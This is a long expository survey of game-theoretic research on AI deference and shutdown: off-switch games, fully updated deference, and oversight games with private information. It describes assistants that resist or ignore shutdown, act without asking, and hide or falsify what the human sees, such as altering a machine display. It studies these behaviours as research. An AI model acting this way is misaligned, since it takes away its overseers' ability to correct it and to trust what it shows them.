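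In 1,000 simulations, the human sent 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Three assistants that also tracked their uncertainty made broadly similar decisions to one another, even though two of them used fairly rough approximations. The first result follows directly from the theorem, since the simulated humans made errors. The second is more useful to a designer because exact calculations are rarely practical.

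Now suppose the human sends the assistant a signal about the files before the assistant chooses. The table shows how the signal changes the value of waiting.

| What the assistant learns first | Best value without waiting | Value of waiting if she makes no errors | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| A signal that is right 90% of the time | 5.7 | 7 | 9% after "delete", 11% after "keep" |
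| A signal that is always right | 7 | 7 | 0% |

After a perfect signal, the assistant deletes the files exactly when the human wants it to, so asking her again adds nothing. She is no worse off, but the assistant no longer has a reason to wait. If waiting has even a slight drawback or chance of error, the assistant will prefer not to wait. Better teaching at the start therefore weakens the protection that the assistant's own incentives give her later.

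### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

An assistant could also learn what she wants by watching her. Suppose it could bypass her, learn U by observation, and then decide about the files. If observation lowers the value by k, this option is worth 7 − k. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5.7, so bypassing her is better whenever k is below 1.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that her decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with another source, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then choose.

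This leads to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The assistant defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no more reason to defer than an assistant with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off, since staying on lets it finish learning and then act on what it learned. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that the argument came from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, in response to CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

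Defenders of assistance games reply that refusing to switch off is harmful only if the assistant learns the wrong thing. If its prior includes the human's true goal and its model of her behaviour is accurate, it refuses only when she would be better off with it left on. On this view, a more capable assistant should make fewer mistakes.

The first part of the reply is right, but accepting it means giving up most of what people want from an off switch. They want one because they don't know how to write a prior that leads to the right goal. Greater capability doesn't solve this, because the prior determines what the assistant counts as a mistake. An assistant that gives the human's true goal a probability of zero will never learn it, however much evidence it sees.

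Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming error can leave the human unable to correct the assistant. The assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. She recommends an action, but the assistant makes the final choice. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes it treat the −50 as +54. The faulty assistant values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the assistant is faulty and the risky option is bad, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. She can never get more than 2 in the other cases, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

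Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the assistant still decides whether to obey it. Carey tries several repairs:

- Programmers hard-code the assistant to obey. The human can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the assistant can avoid the situation in which the command works, the faulty one does so, and the expected payoff is negative again.
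- The assistant gets a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets 0.
- The assistant gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the command costs it slightly more than facing it. If avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit, the assistant avoids it.

So moving last protects the human only if the assistant can't take that move away earlier. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply to any of these games, because it requires the assistant to have correct beliefs given the evidence. Carey's 10% is only an illustration, not an estimate of how often real systems would contain such an error.

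A mistaken model of the human has similar effects. In a comment on the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), Adam Gleave imagines an assistant convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it might decide that you are biased against admitting how plain your tastes are. Even an assistant open to evidence can ignore correction if the human's actions, read literally, can never change its belief enough. Rohin Shah suggests that the assistant should consider many different models, or use methods that allow the range of models to grow. This makes the assistant less likely to become completely certain of a wrong answer, but it can't guarantee that the range includes the right one.

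Other researchers have tried to make the assistant defer without relying on its uncertainty about U. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives it five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and finally the task. This assistant would wait before deleting the files no matter how sure it was about U. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals that give an assistant no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. This also matters during training, because an assistant that has only partly learned its goal may otherwise resist learning the rest.

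These approaches address the objection about certainty more directly than a better prior does, but someone still has to implement the deference correctly. That may be easier than specifying everything a person values. Carey similarly recommends making shutdown commands depend on one small verified module instead of the whole prior.

### When the assistant has to ask repeatedly

The off-switch game has only one decision and no penalty for asking the human. Freedman and Gleave drop each assumption in turn. When the game has many rounds, the assistant may ignore an order to switch off, even if its beliefs are correct. When asking carries a penalty, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, but it still switches off if the human tells it to.

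Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth +1. The assistant proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, the assistant would have no reason to disobey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next round, which could be worth up to 99 in total. The assistant has learned that she dislikes the first action, but it treats her order to switch off as only a rejection of that action.

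Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the human say "wait", which tells the assistant to try something else. If she tells it to switch off instead, the assistant can conclude that nothing else it might do is worthwhile.

Human error is a bigger problem over many rounds, because long plans are hard to evaluate. If the human wrongly stops good plans 10% of the time, the assistant may do better by ignoring some of her instructions. She can avoid this by approving only plans in which the assistant checks with her before every small step. But then the number of questions grows with the length of the task, and a household robot would have to ask permission even to pick up a mug.

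These two repairs conflict, because smaller steps are easier to judge but less worth asking about. If the file deletion is split into 100 independent steps, each with the same odds and a hundredth of the stakes, asking about a step prevents an expected loss of only 0.06. The assistant should then ask only if the question itself causes a smaller loss.

Freedman and Gleave argue that an assistant can fail to ask without being dangerous. In their examples, an assistant that disobeys a shutdown command usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They suggest studying "near-corrigible" assistants, which ask only when they are really uncertain. This is a reasonable aim for everyday tasks, but it doesn't protect against Carey's faulty assistant, which isn't uncertain at all.

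### When both choose at the same time

In the off-switch game, the human sees the assistant's proposal before she responds. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) has both players choose at the same time. An existing AI system, which isn't retrained, suggests an action. The assistant chooses whether to play (go ahead with the action) or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the assistant asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the suggested action goes ahead.

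Their main theorem is that switching from asking to playing in some situation can't make the human worse off if the assistant does at least as well by playing there. The theorem has two conditions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that one function, Φ, changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The human's payoff is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the assistant's policy. Second, this remainder must not fall when the assistant switches from asking to playing, so the human can't get some separate benefit from its questions.

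The result holds because Φ doesn't fall when playing is at least as good for the assistant. By the second condition, the remainder doesn't fall either, so the human's payoff doesn't fall.

With a shared payoff, both conditions hold automatically, and the theorem implies only that what helps one player helps the other. The theorem is more informative when the payoffs differ, but then a designer has to set the costs and penalties so that the conditions hold. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

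The theorem also takes the human's current policy as given, which matters a lot when the players choose simultaneously. Overman and Bayati's grid experiment has a shared penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single step where the suggested action is certainly unsafe, and leaving out other costs, the payoffs are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
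|---|---|---|
| Assistant plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Assistant asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the assistant to ask and the human to oversee, but it is also a Nash equilibrium for the assistant to play and the human to trust. Asking wastes 0.1 if the human is going to trust the assistant anyway, and overseeing wastes 0.1 if the assistant is going to play anyway. The theorem holds here but doesn't rule out the worse equilibrium, because playing is better for both of them than asking when the human trusts the assistant.

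Letting the human see the assistant's question before she chooses whether to oversee solves this coordination problem. Once the assistant has asked, she prefers to oversee, so the assistant can ask knowing that she will. Overman and Bayati have the two move simultaneously because people can't monitor every decision in real time. That is realistic for an overseer with many systems to watch, but it causes the problem, which a notification could remove.

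They also prove that, if some pair of policies is completely safe, a safe pair with the least oversight is stable as long as neither player considers unsafe changes. This result doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium, so it matters which equilibrium the players learn.

In the grid experiment, the two players learned to reach the good outcome. The system had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava to it. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so each correction was a random safe move. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end both players intervened about 28% of the time. Both had started out intervening about half the time, which probably helped, because the system often happened to ask when the overseer was overseeing.

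The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with risky gaps in the instructions, such as a request to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters trained separately, one as the assistant and the other as the human, using the same reward. On tasks they hadn't trained on, the assistant asked in 99.4% of risky situations and the simulated human oversaw in 99.8%. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

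This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate without talking. We can't infer much from it about whether people would oversee at the right moments, because both players were models that the researchers trained on the same penalties. The researchers had also decided in advance which situations were risky.

### When the human can always override

In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022), the human has the last move at every step, and the assistant doesn't choose whether she gets it. She sees the action the assistant proposes and can either let it happen or replace it with any action of her own, though overriding takes her some effort.

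Suppose overriding the file deletion reduces the payoff by d. If she sees every proposal without effort and makes no errors, she overrides only when she needs the files, so the arrangement is worth 7 − 0.3d as long as d is below 20. If the assistant instead needs her approval for every proposal, and giving or refusing it reduces the payoff by c, the arrangement is worth 7 − c. When c and d are both 5, the override arrangement is worth 5.5 and the approval arrangement only 2. If d is 20 or more, she lets the assistant delete files she needs.

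Over many steps, she also has to predict what the assistant will do later. Çelikok and colleagues assume that she is optimistic and expects it to agree with her from the next step on. She then overrides if

(value of her preferred action) − (value of the proposed action) > cost of overriding,

with both values calculated from her own view of the task. She and the assistant may see the task differently, so this isn't strictly an assistance game.

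In one simulation, the human wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She thinks she can resist, and when she gets there, she can't. The assistant would like to take her to the restaurant, and the result depends on the cost of overriding:

- At 0.2 or less, she overrides the assistant whenever she disagrees and ends up with a doughnut.
- Between 0.21 and 0.4, she would still take control near the doughnut shop. The assistant learns this from her overrides and proposes a detour that takes two extra steps. She doesn't think the two steps are worth the effort of overriding, so she reaches the restaurant.
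- Above 0.4, the assistant can drive straight past the shop, because stopping it is too much trouble.

In a second simulation, the human overestimated the risk of some moves. The assistant worked out her mistake within about ten steps and earned more than she would have alone. In the reverse case, where the assistant had the wrong model, it learned a better policy from her overrides.

In an earlier model by Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the assistant commits to a whole policy, which the human then sees and responds to. Çelikok and colleagues think it more realistic that she sees only the current proposal. She then doesn't need to understand the entire policy, but she is exposed to a series of small losses. An optimistic human, who expects no disagreement after the current step, accepts any step that looks less bad than an override. If the assistant is wrong about the task, it can therefore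 lead her far from what she wants through steps that each seem too minor to stop.

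## Correction when the human and the assistant see different things

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth, so the assistant loses nothing by letting her decide. Real assistants often know things the human doesn't. For example, a coding agent has read the code it wants to run, but the person approving it usually hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the order of moves but drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows.

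In their game, chance picks a state S, and each player gets an observation that depends on it, Oᴴ for the human and Oᴬ for the assistant. Her observation includes her own preferences. As before, the assistant then acts, switches itself off, or waits for her decision. The shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. In the examples below, it is 0 if the action doesn't go ahead. Asking doesn't lower the payoff, the human makes no errors, and the game lasts one round. These assumptions remove most of the earlier reasons for an assistant not to ask, so any that remain come from what each player sees.

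### Deleting files on an unknown system

The human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of them, either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
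|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from allowing the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

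Now suppose the human answers as before, but the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code runs only on 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair. Even when the two share a payoff, asking carries no penalty and the human makes no errors, an optimal assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

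This is because her answer can depend on the version but not on the code. If the assistant asks about both kinds of code, she has to refuse both on version 1.0, including the legacy code that would have worked. Running legacy code without asking recovers the payoff of 3 in that case. The other three outcomes are the same under both policies, because on version 2.0 she would have allowed the legacy code anyway.

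### What a request tells her

If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. Her expected payoff from allowing the request then falls from −1 to −5 on version 1.0 and rises from 2 to 5 on version 2.0. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication, from which she can learn one bit of information about what the assistant saw.

The extra bit makes her more certain of her answer in this game, but it changes her answer in another of their examples. The state is a pair of numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. The human sees the first number and the assistant sees the second. If the assistant always waits, the human expects ½ from allowing the action whichever number she sees, so she always allows it and the average payoff is ½.

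If the assistant instead acts without asking when it sees a 1 and asks first when it sees a 2, she can infer from a request that the second number is 2. She then refuses if her own number is also 2, and the average rises to ¾. This works only if she knows when the assistant asks, and she learns nothing from a request if it always asks.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

A player's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player has seen. The assistant's observation is redundant when P(S | Oᴴ, Oᴬ) = P(S | Oᴴ), for example when the assistant sees only a blurred copy of the human's screen.

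Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits. The better-informed player can make the decision alone, even without knowing the whole state. The original result that an assistant can always defer to a rational human is a special case, because the human in that setting knows everything the assistant knows.

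The second half of the theorem brings back the problem of fully updated deference, because the observation that the assistant might come to know includes the human's preferences.

### More information never lowers the best payoff

To compare cases between these extremes, Garber and colleagues use the definition of a garbling from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). A garbling is a rule that turns a pair of observations into a new pair, possibly at random. Replacing "version 1.1" with "version 1-point-something" is a garbling, and so is flipping a sensor reading 10% of the time.

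A garbling is independent if each player's new observation depends only on that player's old one. It is coordinated if it is a random mixture of independent garblings. For example, a coin toss unrelated to the state might decide whether both players get blurred readings. One set of observations is more informative than another if a coordinated garbling of the first produces the second.

According to the theorem, one set of observations is more informative than another if and only if it gives at least as high an optimal payoff in every game of this kind. More informative observations never lower the optimal payoff because, as noted earlier, players who share a payoff can ignore extra information. David Blackwell proved the theorem for a single decision-maker in the 1950s.

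The number game shows why the garbling has to be coordinated. Suppose a machine takes both numbers as input and shows the human only whether they differ, while the assistant sees nothing. Neither player sees their original number any more, but the human now knows exactly when to allow the action, so the payoff rises from ¾ to 1. The machine combines the two observations and so gives her information that only the assistant had before, which a coordinated garbling can't do.

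### Better information, fewer requests

The optimal payoff can't fall when a player learns more, but the assistant may wait less. In a variant of the file game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she allows the code. If it is 1, both types lose on average, so she refuses. The assistant's best policy is always to wait, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

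If she sees the full number, she refuses the code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant now runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. The average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the assistant waits half as often.

Seeing the full version number improves her answers about type B but worsens them about type A. If the assistant asked about type A, she would refuse it on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 1.1, where it doesn't. When she saw only the first digit, asking about type A earned a total of 3 across the three versions, compared with 2 for running it without asking. With the full number, asking earns only 1. For type B, asking earns 6 instead of 3.

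Making the assistant less informed can also reduce waiting. In the next example, the human is either a novice or an expert programmer, and the assistant offers to fix all the bugs in her code but may introduce new ones. Again, all combinations are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The novice always allows the fix and the expert always refuses it. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks first if there are few or some bugs and goes ahead without asking if there are many. It gets every positive payoff and avoids every negative one, for an average of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", going ahead in those two cases gives a total payoff of 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, while asking gives only 3 + 4 = 7. It therefore asks only when there are few bugs, and its average payoff falls to 5/3. The share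 of cases in which it asks falls from two thirds to one third.

Both results have the same explanation. Any pair of policies determines the set of cells in which the action goes ahead. That set includes a whole column when the assistant acts unasked, but only the rows the human approves when it waits. Better information splits a row or a column, which makes new sets available. The optimal pair of policies produces the best available set, which may require more waiting or less. With three versions, the best new set is every cell except the −5, which is possible only if the assistant runs type A unasked. In the bug example, the best new set requires an extra request.

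### Letting the players talk

If the problem is that each player knows something the other doesn't, an obvious remedy is to let them talk. Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect the payoff) before the assistant moves. Like extra observations, extra messages can't lower the optimal payoff.

If the assistant has enough messages to report everything it has seen, it can always wait without loss. In the first file game, it says "legacy" or "modern", the human allows only compatible code, and the payoff is 2. If instead the human can report everything she has seen, the assistant never has to wait. She states her version, the assistant runs the code only if it is compatible, and the payoff is again 2.

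A channel that is too small for a full report can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example whose printed payoffs leave a tie between always waiting and waiting less. This variant removes the tie, with the human seeing the version and the assistant the type:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Version 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
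| Version 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the assistant can't send messages, it always waits, and the human allows the code only on version 4, for an average of 2.5. With two possible messages, it waits with types 1 and 2 and tells her which one it has, but runs type 3 without asking, which raises the average to 3.25. If it also waited with type 3, two types would have to share a message, and the average would be 3.17 at best. With three messages, it can identify every type, so it always waits again, and the average rises to 3.58.

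Taking messages away from the human can also make the assistant wait less often. In another of their examples, letting the human send a yes-or-no message raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3 and the share of cases in which the assistant waits from 20% to 40%. Without the message, some cases are so risky that the assistant switches itself off instead of asking.

### A human who ignores what a request implies

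Real people may not work out what the assistant saw that made it ask. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides from her own observation alone, as if the request told her nothing. In experiments they cite, people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only a step or two ahead about each other. This assumption about the human also makes the game easier to solve. Deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete in general, but if she ignores the request, an algorithm can find her policy and the assistant's best response in polynomial time.

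The surprising results about waiting hold even if the human infers nothing from a request, because she gives the same answers either way in both the three-version game and the bug example.

The guarantee about payoffs does depend on it. In this game, the human again knows something about the version and the assistant knows the type of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 1 |
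| Version 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Version 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she has version 3, she refuses on version 3 and otherwise allows the code, which is worth ¼ on average. The assistant waits with type A and switches itself off with type B, so the average payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = ½. If she sees the exact version, she also refuses on version 2, where allowing the code has an expected payoff of −½. The assistant's best response is then to wait with both types, so her extra information makes it wait more but lowers the average payoff to (1 + 1)/6 = ⅓.

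A human who understood that the assistant asks only about type A would allow it on version 2 and keep the payoff at ½. Extra information for the assistant still can't hurt, because it can treat a human with fixed habits as part of its environment. But the assistant can have a reason to keep information from the human. Emmons and colleagues study this motive directly.

Ignoring a request can be much more harmful when the assistant has seen a hazard. Overman and Bayati cite the work on private information as relevant to overseeing systems more capable than the overseer, but both players in their own game have full information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both players private information. In its main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if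 a bracket is damaged. The robot can detect the damage, but the operator can't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of it.

The human expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab, so she would allow it if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and it goes ahead even when it knows the bracket is damaged.

If the operator took a request to mean that the bracket was damaged, she would stop the robot. The robot gives only a 50% chance that she has the preferences described above, but once it finds damage, asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than going ahead. Tong also partially analyzes repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from outcomes and earlier requests, though her response to a request comes one round late.

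The remedy depends on the robot asking only when something is wrong. If it asked about every shelf, she would learn nothing from a request and would rely on her 30% estimate again.

### Should a designer want the assistant to wait anyway?

In these examples, when the human understands the assistant's policy, the actions it takes without asking her raise the payoff she wants to maximise. Garber and colleagues argue that these actions still matter because it is useful to know when an assistant will avoid its off switch, whether or not avoiding it is good, and because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human wants.

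In the first file game, always waiting lowers the average payoff by ¾ and adds a request in half of all cases. For a designer who values deference for its own sake, always waiting is therefore worthwhile if each additional request is worth more than 1.5.

Requiring the assistant to wait also removes the conflict between information and deference. The human then makes every decision from her own observation, so, by Blackwell's theorem, more information can't make her worse off. In the three-version game, seeing the full version number raises the payoff under this rule from 1 to 7/6. The designer gives up the additional 1/6 that the assistant could have gained by running type A unasked.

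Nayebi's assistant, which is designed to put deference first, works this way. Nayebi presents it as an answer to the finding that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant wait less. The assistant can also send messages, which must be truthful. In the first file game, waiting in silence is worth 1, while waiting and naming the code is worth 2. Truthfulness doesn't require the assistant to name the code, because it can stay silent without lying. Its reason to name the code is the task reward, which has the lowest priority.

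Nayebi also proves that deference and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an assistant can defer perfectly and still leave her worse off on average. The design avoids this if she switches the assistant off whenever her information favours doing so, and if shutting down isn't harmful on average. But this guarantees only that the expected task payoff won't be negative. In the file game, expected payoffs of 1 and 7/4 both meet that standard, so it doesn't measure how much the human loses when the assistant waits.

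The case for waiting is stronger if the designer doubts that the human and the assistant share the same payoffs. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files, a loss of 20, but the assistant's payoff function still records a loss of 1. The human knows the true figure.

| Assistant's policy | True average payoff |
|---|---|
| Runs legacy code unasked, waits with modern code | (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3 |
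| Always waits, says nothing | 0, because she refuses on both versions |
| Always waits and names the code | (3 + 5)/4 = 2 |

The theorem about information no longer applies directly once payoffs differ. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) compare public sources of information across games in general by whether one source can match the equilibrium outcomes another produces, rather than by whether it gives a higher best payoff.

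Waiting and naming the code is the best of the three policies whether the true loss is 1 or 20. The assistant has no reason to lie about the code, because an honest report gives the best result even by its own mistaken payoff. That won't hold for every difference in payoffs. The policy also requires a message that conveys everything relevant and a human who can understand it. One word is enough to distinguish two kinds of code, but an agent that has read a large codebase may have to leave most of what it knows out of a short message. Acting on some of that knowledge without asking can then be better again.

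In the version published in 2025, Garber and colleagues leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice. Their proofs need only one game in which extra information reduces waiting, so the proofs don't show how often giving people more information would have that effect.

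## When a well-meaning assistant limits what the human sees

In the off-switch games with private information, chance determines what the human sees. But an assistant can often influence this, for example by choosing which search results to display or how much of a manual to summarise. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's payoff might use this influence to show her less.

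### One action or a whole policy

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative observation whatever she does herself. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second by garbling the first. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as skipping a diagnostic test because it would delay the job.

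This definition applies to single actions, while a policy-level definition applies to the assistant's whole rule for choosing actions. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could follow a different rule that has the same effects on the world and the reward but lets a human who knows the rule learn more from what she sees.

The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better clues about the temperature and replaces the number with its own estimate. Each replacement is interference at the action level, because an assistant that displays 12 regardless of the weather gives the human no information. But if she knows the number is the assistant's estimate, she can learn more from it than from the original display.

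The policy-level definition also covers physical acts. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the human would show her this and change nothing else, so not trying it counts as interference.

Emmons and colleagues acknowledge some flaws in these definitions. For instance, the definitions don't account for what the human already knows, so hiding a machine's Linux version from someone who saw it a minute ago can count as interference.

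They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy is less certain after interference, but her beliefs stay calibrated. Suppose one job in ten has a problem and the assistant hides one warning in five. A human who knows this and sees no warning puts the chance of a problem at 0.02/0.92 ≈ 2%. If she thinks the assistant never hides warnings, she puts it at zero, so their reason for avoiding the word holds only if she knows the policy.

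### When the assistant has nothing of its own to tell

In one example, the assistant reveals more than it needs to. It installs CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards, on a remote machine with logging switched off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't.

Without a log, running the experiment is worth ½ · 1 − ½ · 2 = −½, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth ½ on average. The best assistant therefore lets her see its failures. But Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training an assistant on feedback from people who see only part of the result can reward it for hiding its failures.

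Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the human can infer from her own observations everything the assistant has observed, some optimal policy pair involves no interference, even at the action level. We can remove the interference from any optimal pair by replacing each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. The human can mentally garble the new observation and act as she did before, so the payoff stays the same. She can do this only because she knows when the assistant would have interfered, which she might not know if it had private information.

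In this pair, she also observes naively, meaning she takes what she sees at face value, as if the assistant never interfered. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't look for a hidden message in the number.

### Filtering a list to share private knowledge

Now suppose the assistant does know something the human doesn't. She asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some aren't available, and some of the available ones won't work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which will work. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list before she sees it. She then installs one version, which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

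If five versions are available and two work, a human who sees the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three that won't work, she always succeeds. Removing them is interference at the action level, yet every optimal policy pair requires it. She doesn't need to know the assistant has filtered the list, because she can pick any version on it.

This is consistent with the rule that extra information can't hurt a single decision-maker, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can learn something from the short list that she can't from the full one. She can tell which versions work, though she no longer learns which others are available. The assistant isn't interfering at the policy level. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair without policy-level interference. They do this by choosing, from the assistant's optimal policies at each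 step, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

Action-level interference is also unnecessary if the assistant can send messages that convey everything it has observed. In this example, it could show the full list and mark the versions that work. The theorem assumes that messages take no effort to read and that the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect these assumptions to fail often enough for interference to matter even when an assistant can write to its user. They could plausibly fail for a long technical report, but not for a list of ten versions, where a word beside each entry would be enough.

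A well-meaning assistant often limits what the human sees because it has room to show only a few facts. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that shares the human's aim and picks a few facts about a case to show her, such as items from a job application. A naive reader takes those facts at face value, while a sophisticated one also considers why the algorithm chose them. A selection rule that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the ideal rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, but the problem for naive readers is tractable if the number of facts is fixed.

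Their simulated naive reader sometimes made smaller errors when shown fewer features. In data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, it did better with ten features chosen separately for each home than with all 43. The CUDA filter likewise works for someone who takes the list at face value, so it doesn't rely on a code that a new user would misread.

### Altering a choice to learn a preference

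The human may also have information that the assistant needs. In another example, she picks one of two machines in a computing cluster. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. She prefers one type of processor and one of the two brands. The assistant sees which machine she picks and later chooses between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. Getting the machine she prefers is worth 1 now and 10 later.

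Suppose both machines on offer use CPUs, one from each maker. If she simply picks her favourite, the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. But it can alter the display so that one of the machines appears to have GPUs. Her pick then reveals what it needs to know, though she gets her preferred brand only by luck. If all preferences are equally likely, the expected payoffs are:

| What happens when both machines use CPUs | Now | Later | Total |
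|---|---|---|---|
| True display; she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Altered display; she picks the type she prefers | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display; she picks the left machine if she prefers GPUs and the right one if she doesn't | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display; she picks her favourite brand and tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If she can't send messages, the third row is an optimal pair without interference, but it needs a code that she and the assistant have somehow agreed on. Emmons and colleagues think this is implausible, so they rule it out by assuming that she acts naively, meaning that when her choice doesn't affect the state of the world, she picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward. With such a human, every optimal pair in this game involves interference, at both the action and the policy level. Letting the assistant send her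 messages doesn't help, because she is the one with information to share. If both can send messages freely, some optimal pair has a naive human and no interference.

Emmons and colleagues explain that an assistant may face many decisions and that asking about each one would be tiresome. But here a single answer would settle all the later choices between GPUs and CPUs, just as a single altered display would. With these payoffs, asking is better if answering reduces the payoff by less than 0.5.

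This works even if the human knows that the display may be false. If the four possible pairs of machines are equally likely, a display that offers both types is real half the time. She still does best to pick the type she prefers, because her choice matters if the display is real and is a gamble on the brand if it isn't. But when the display is false, the assistant is showing her a machine that doesn't exist, and most people would call that deception even if the assistant had warned them that it sometimes does this.

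### Sparing the human a harder decision

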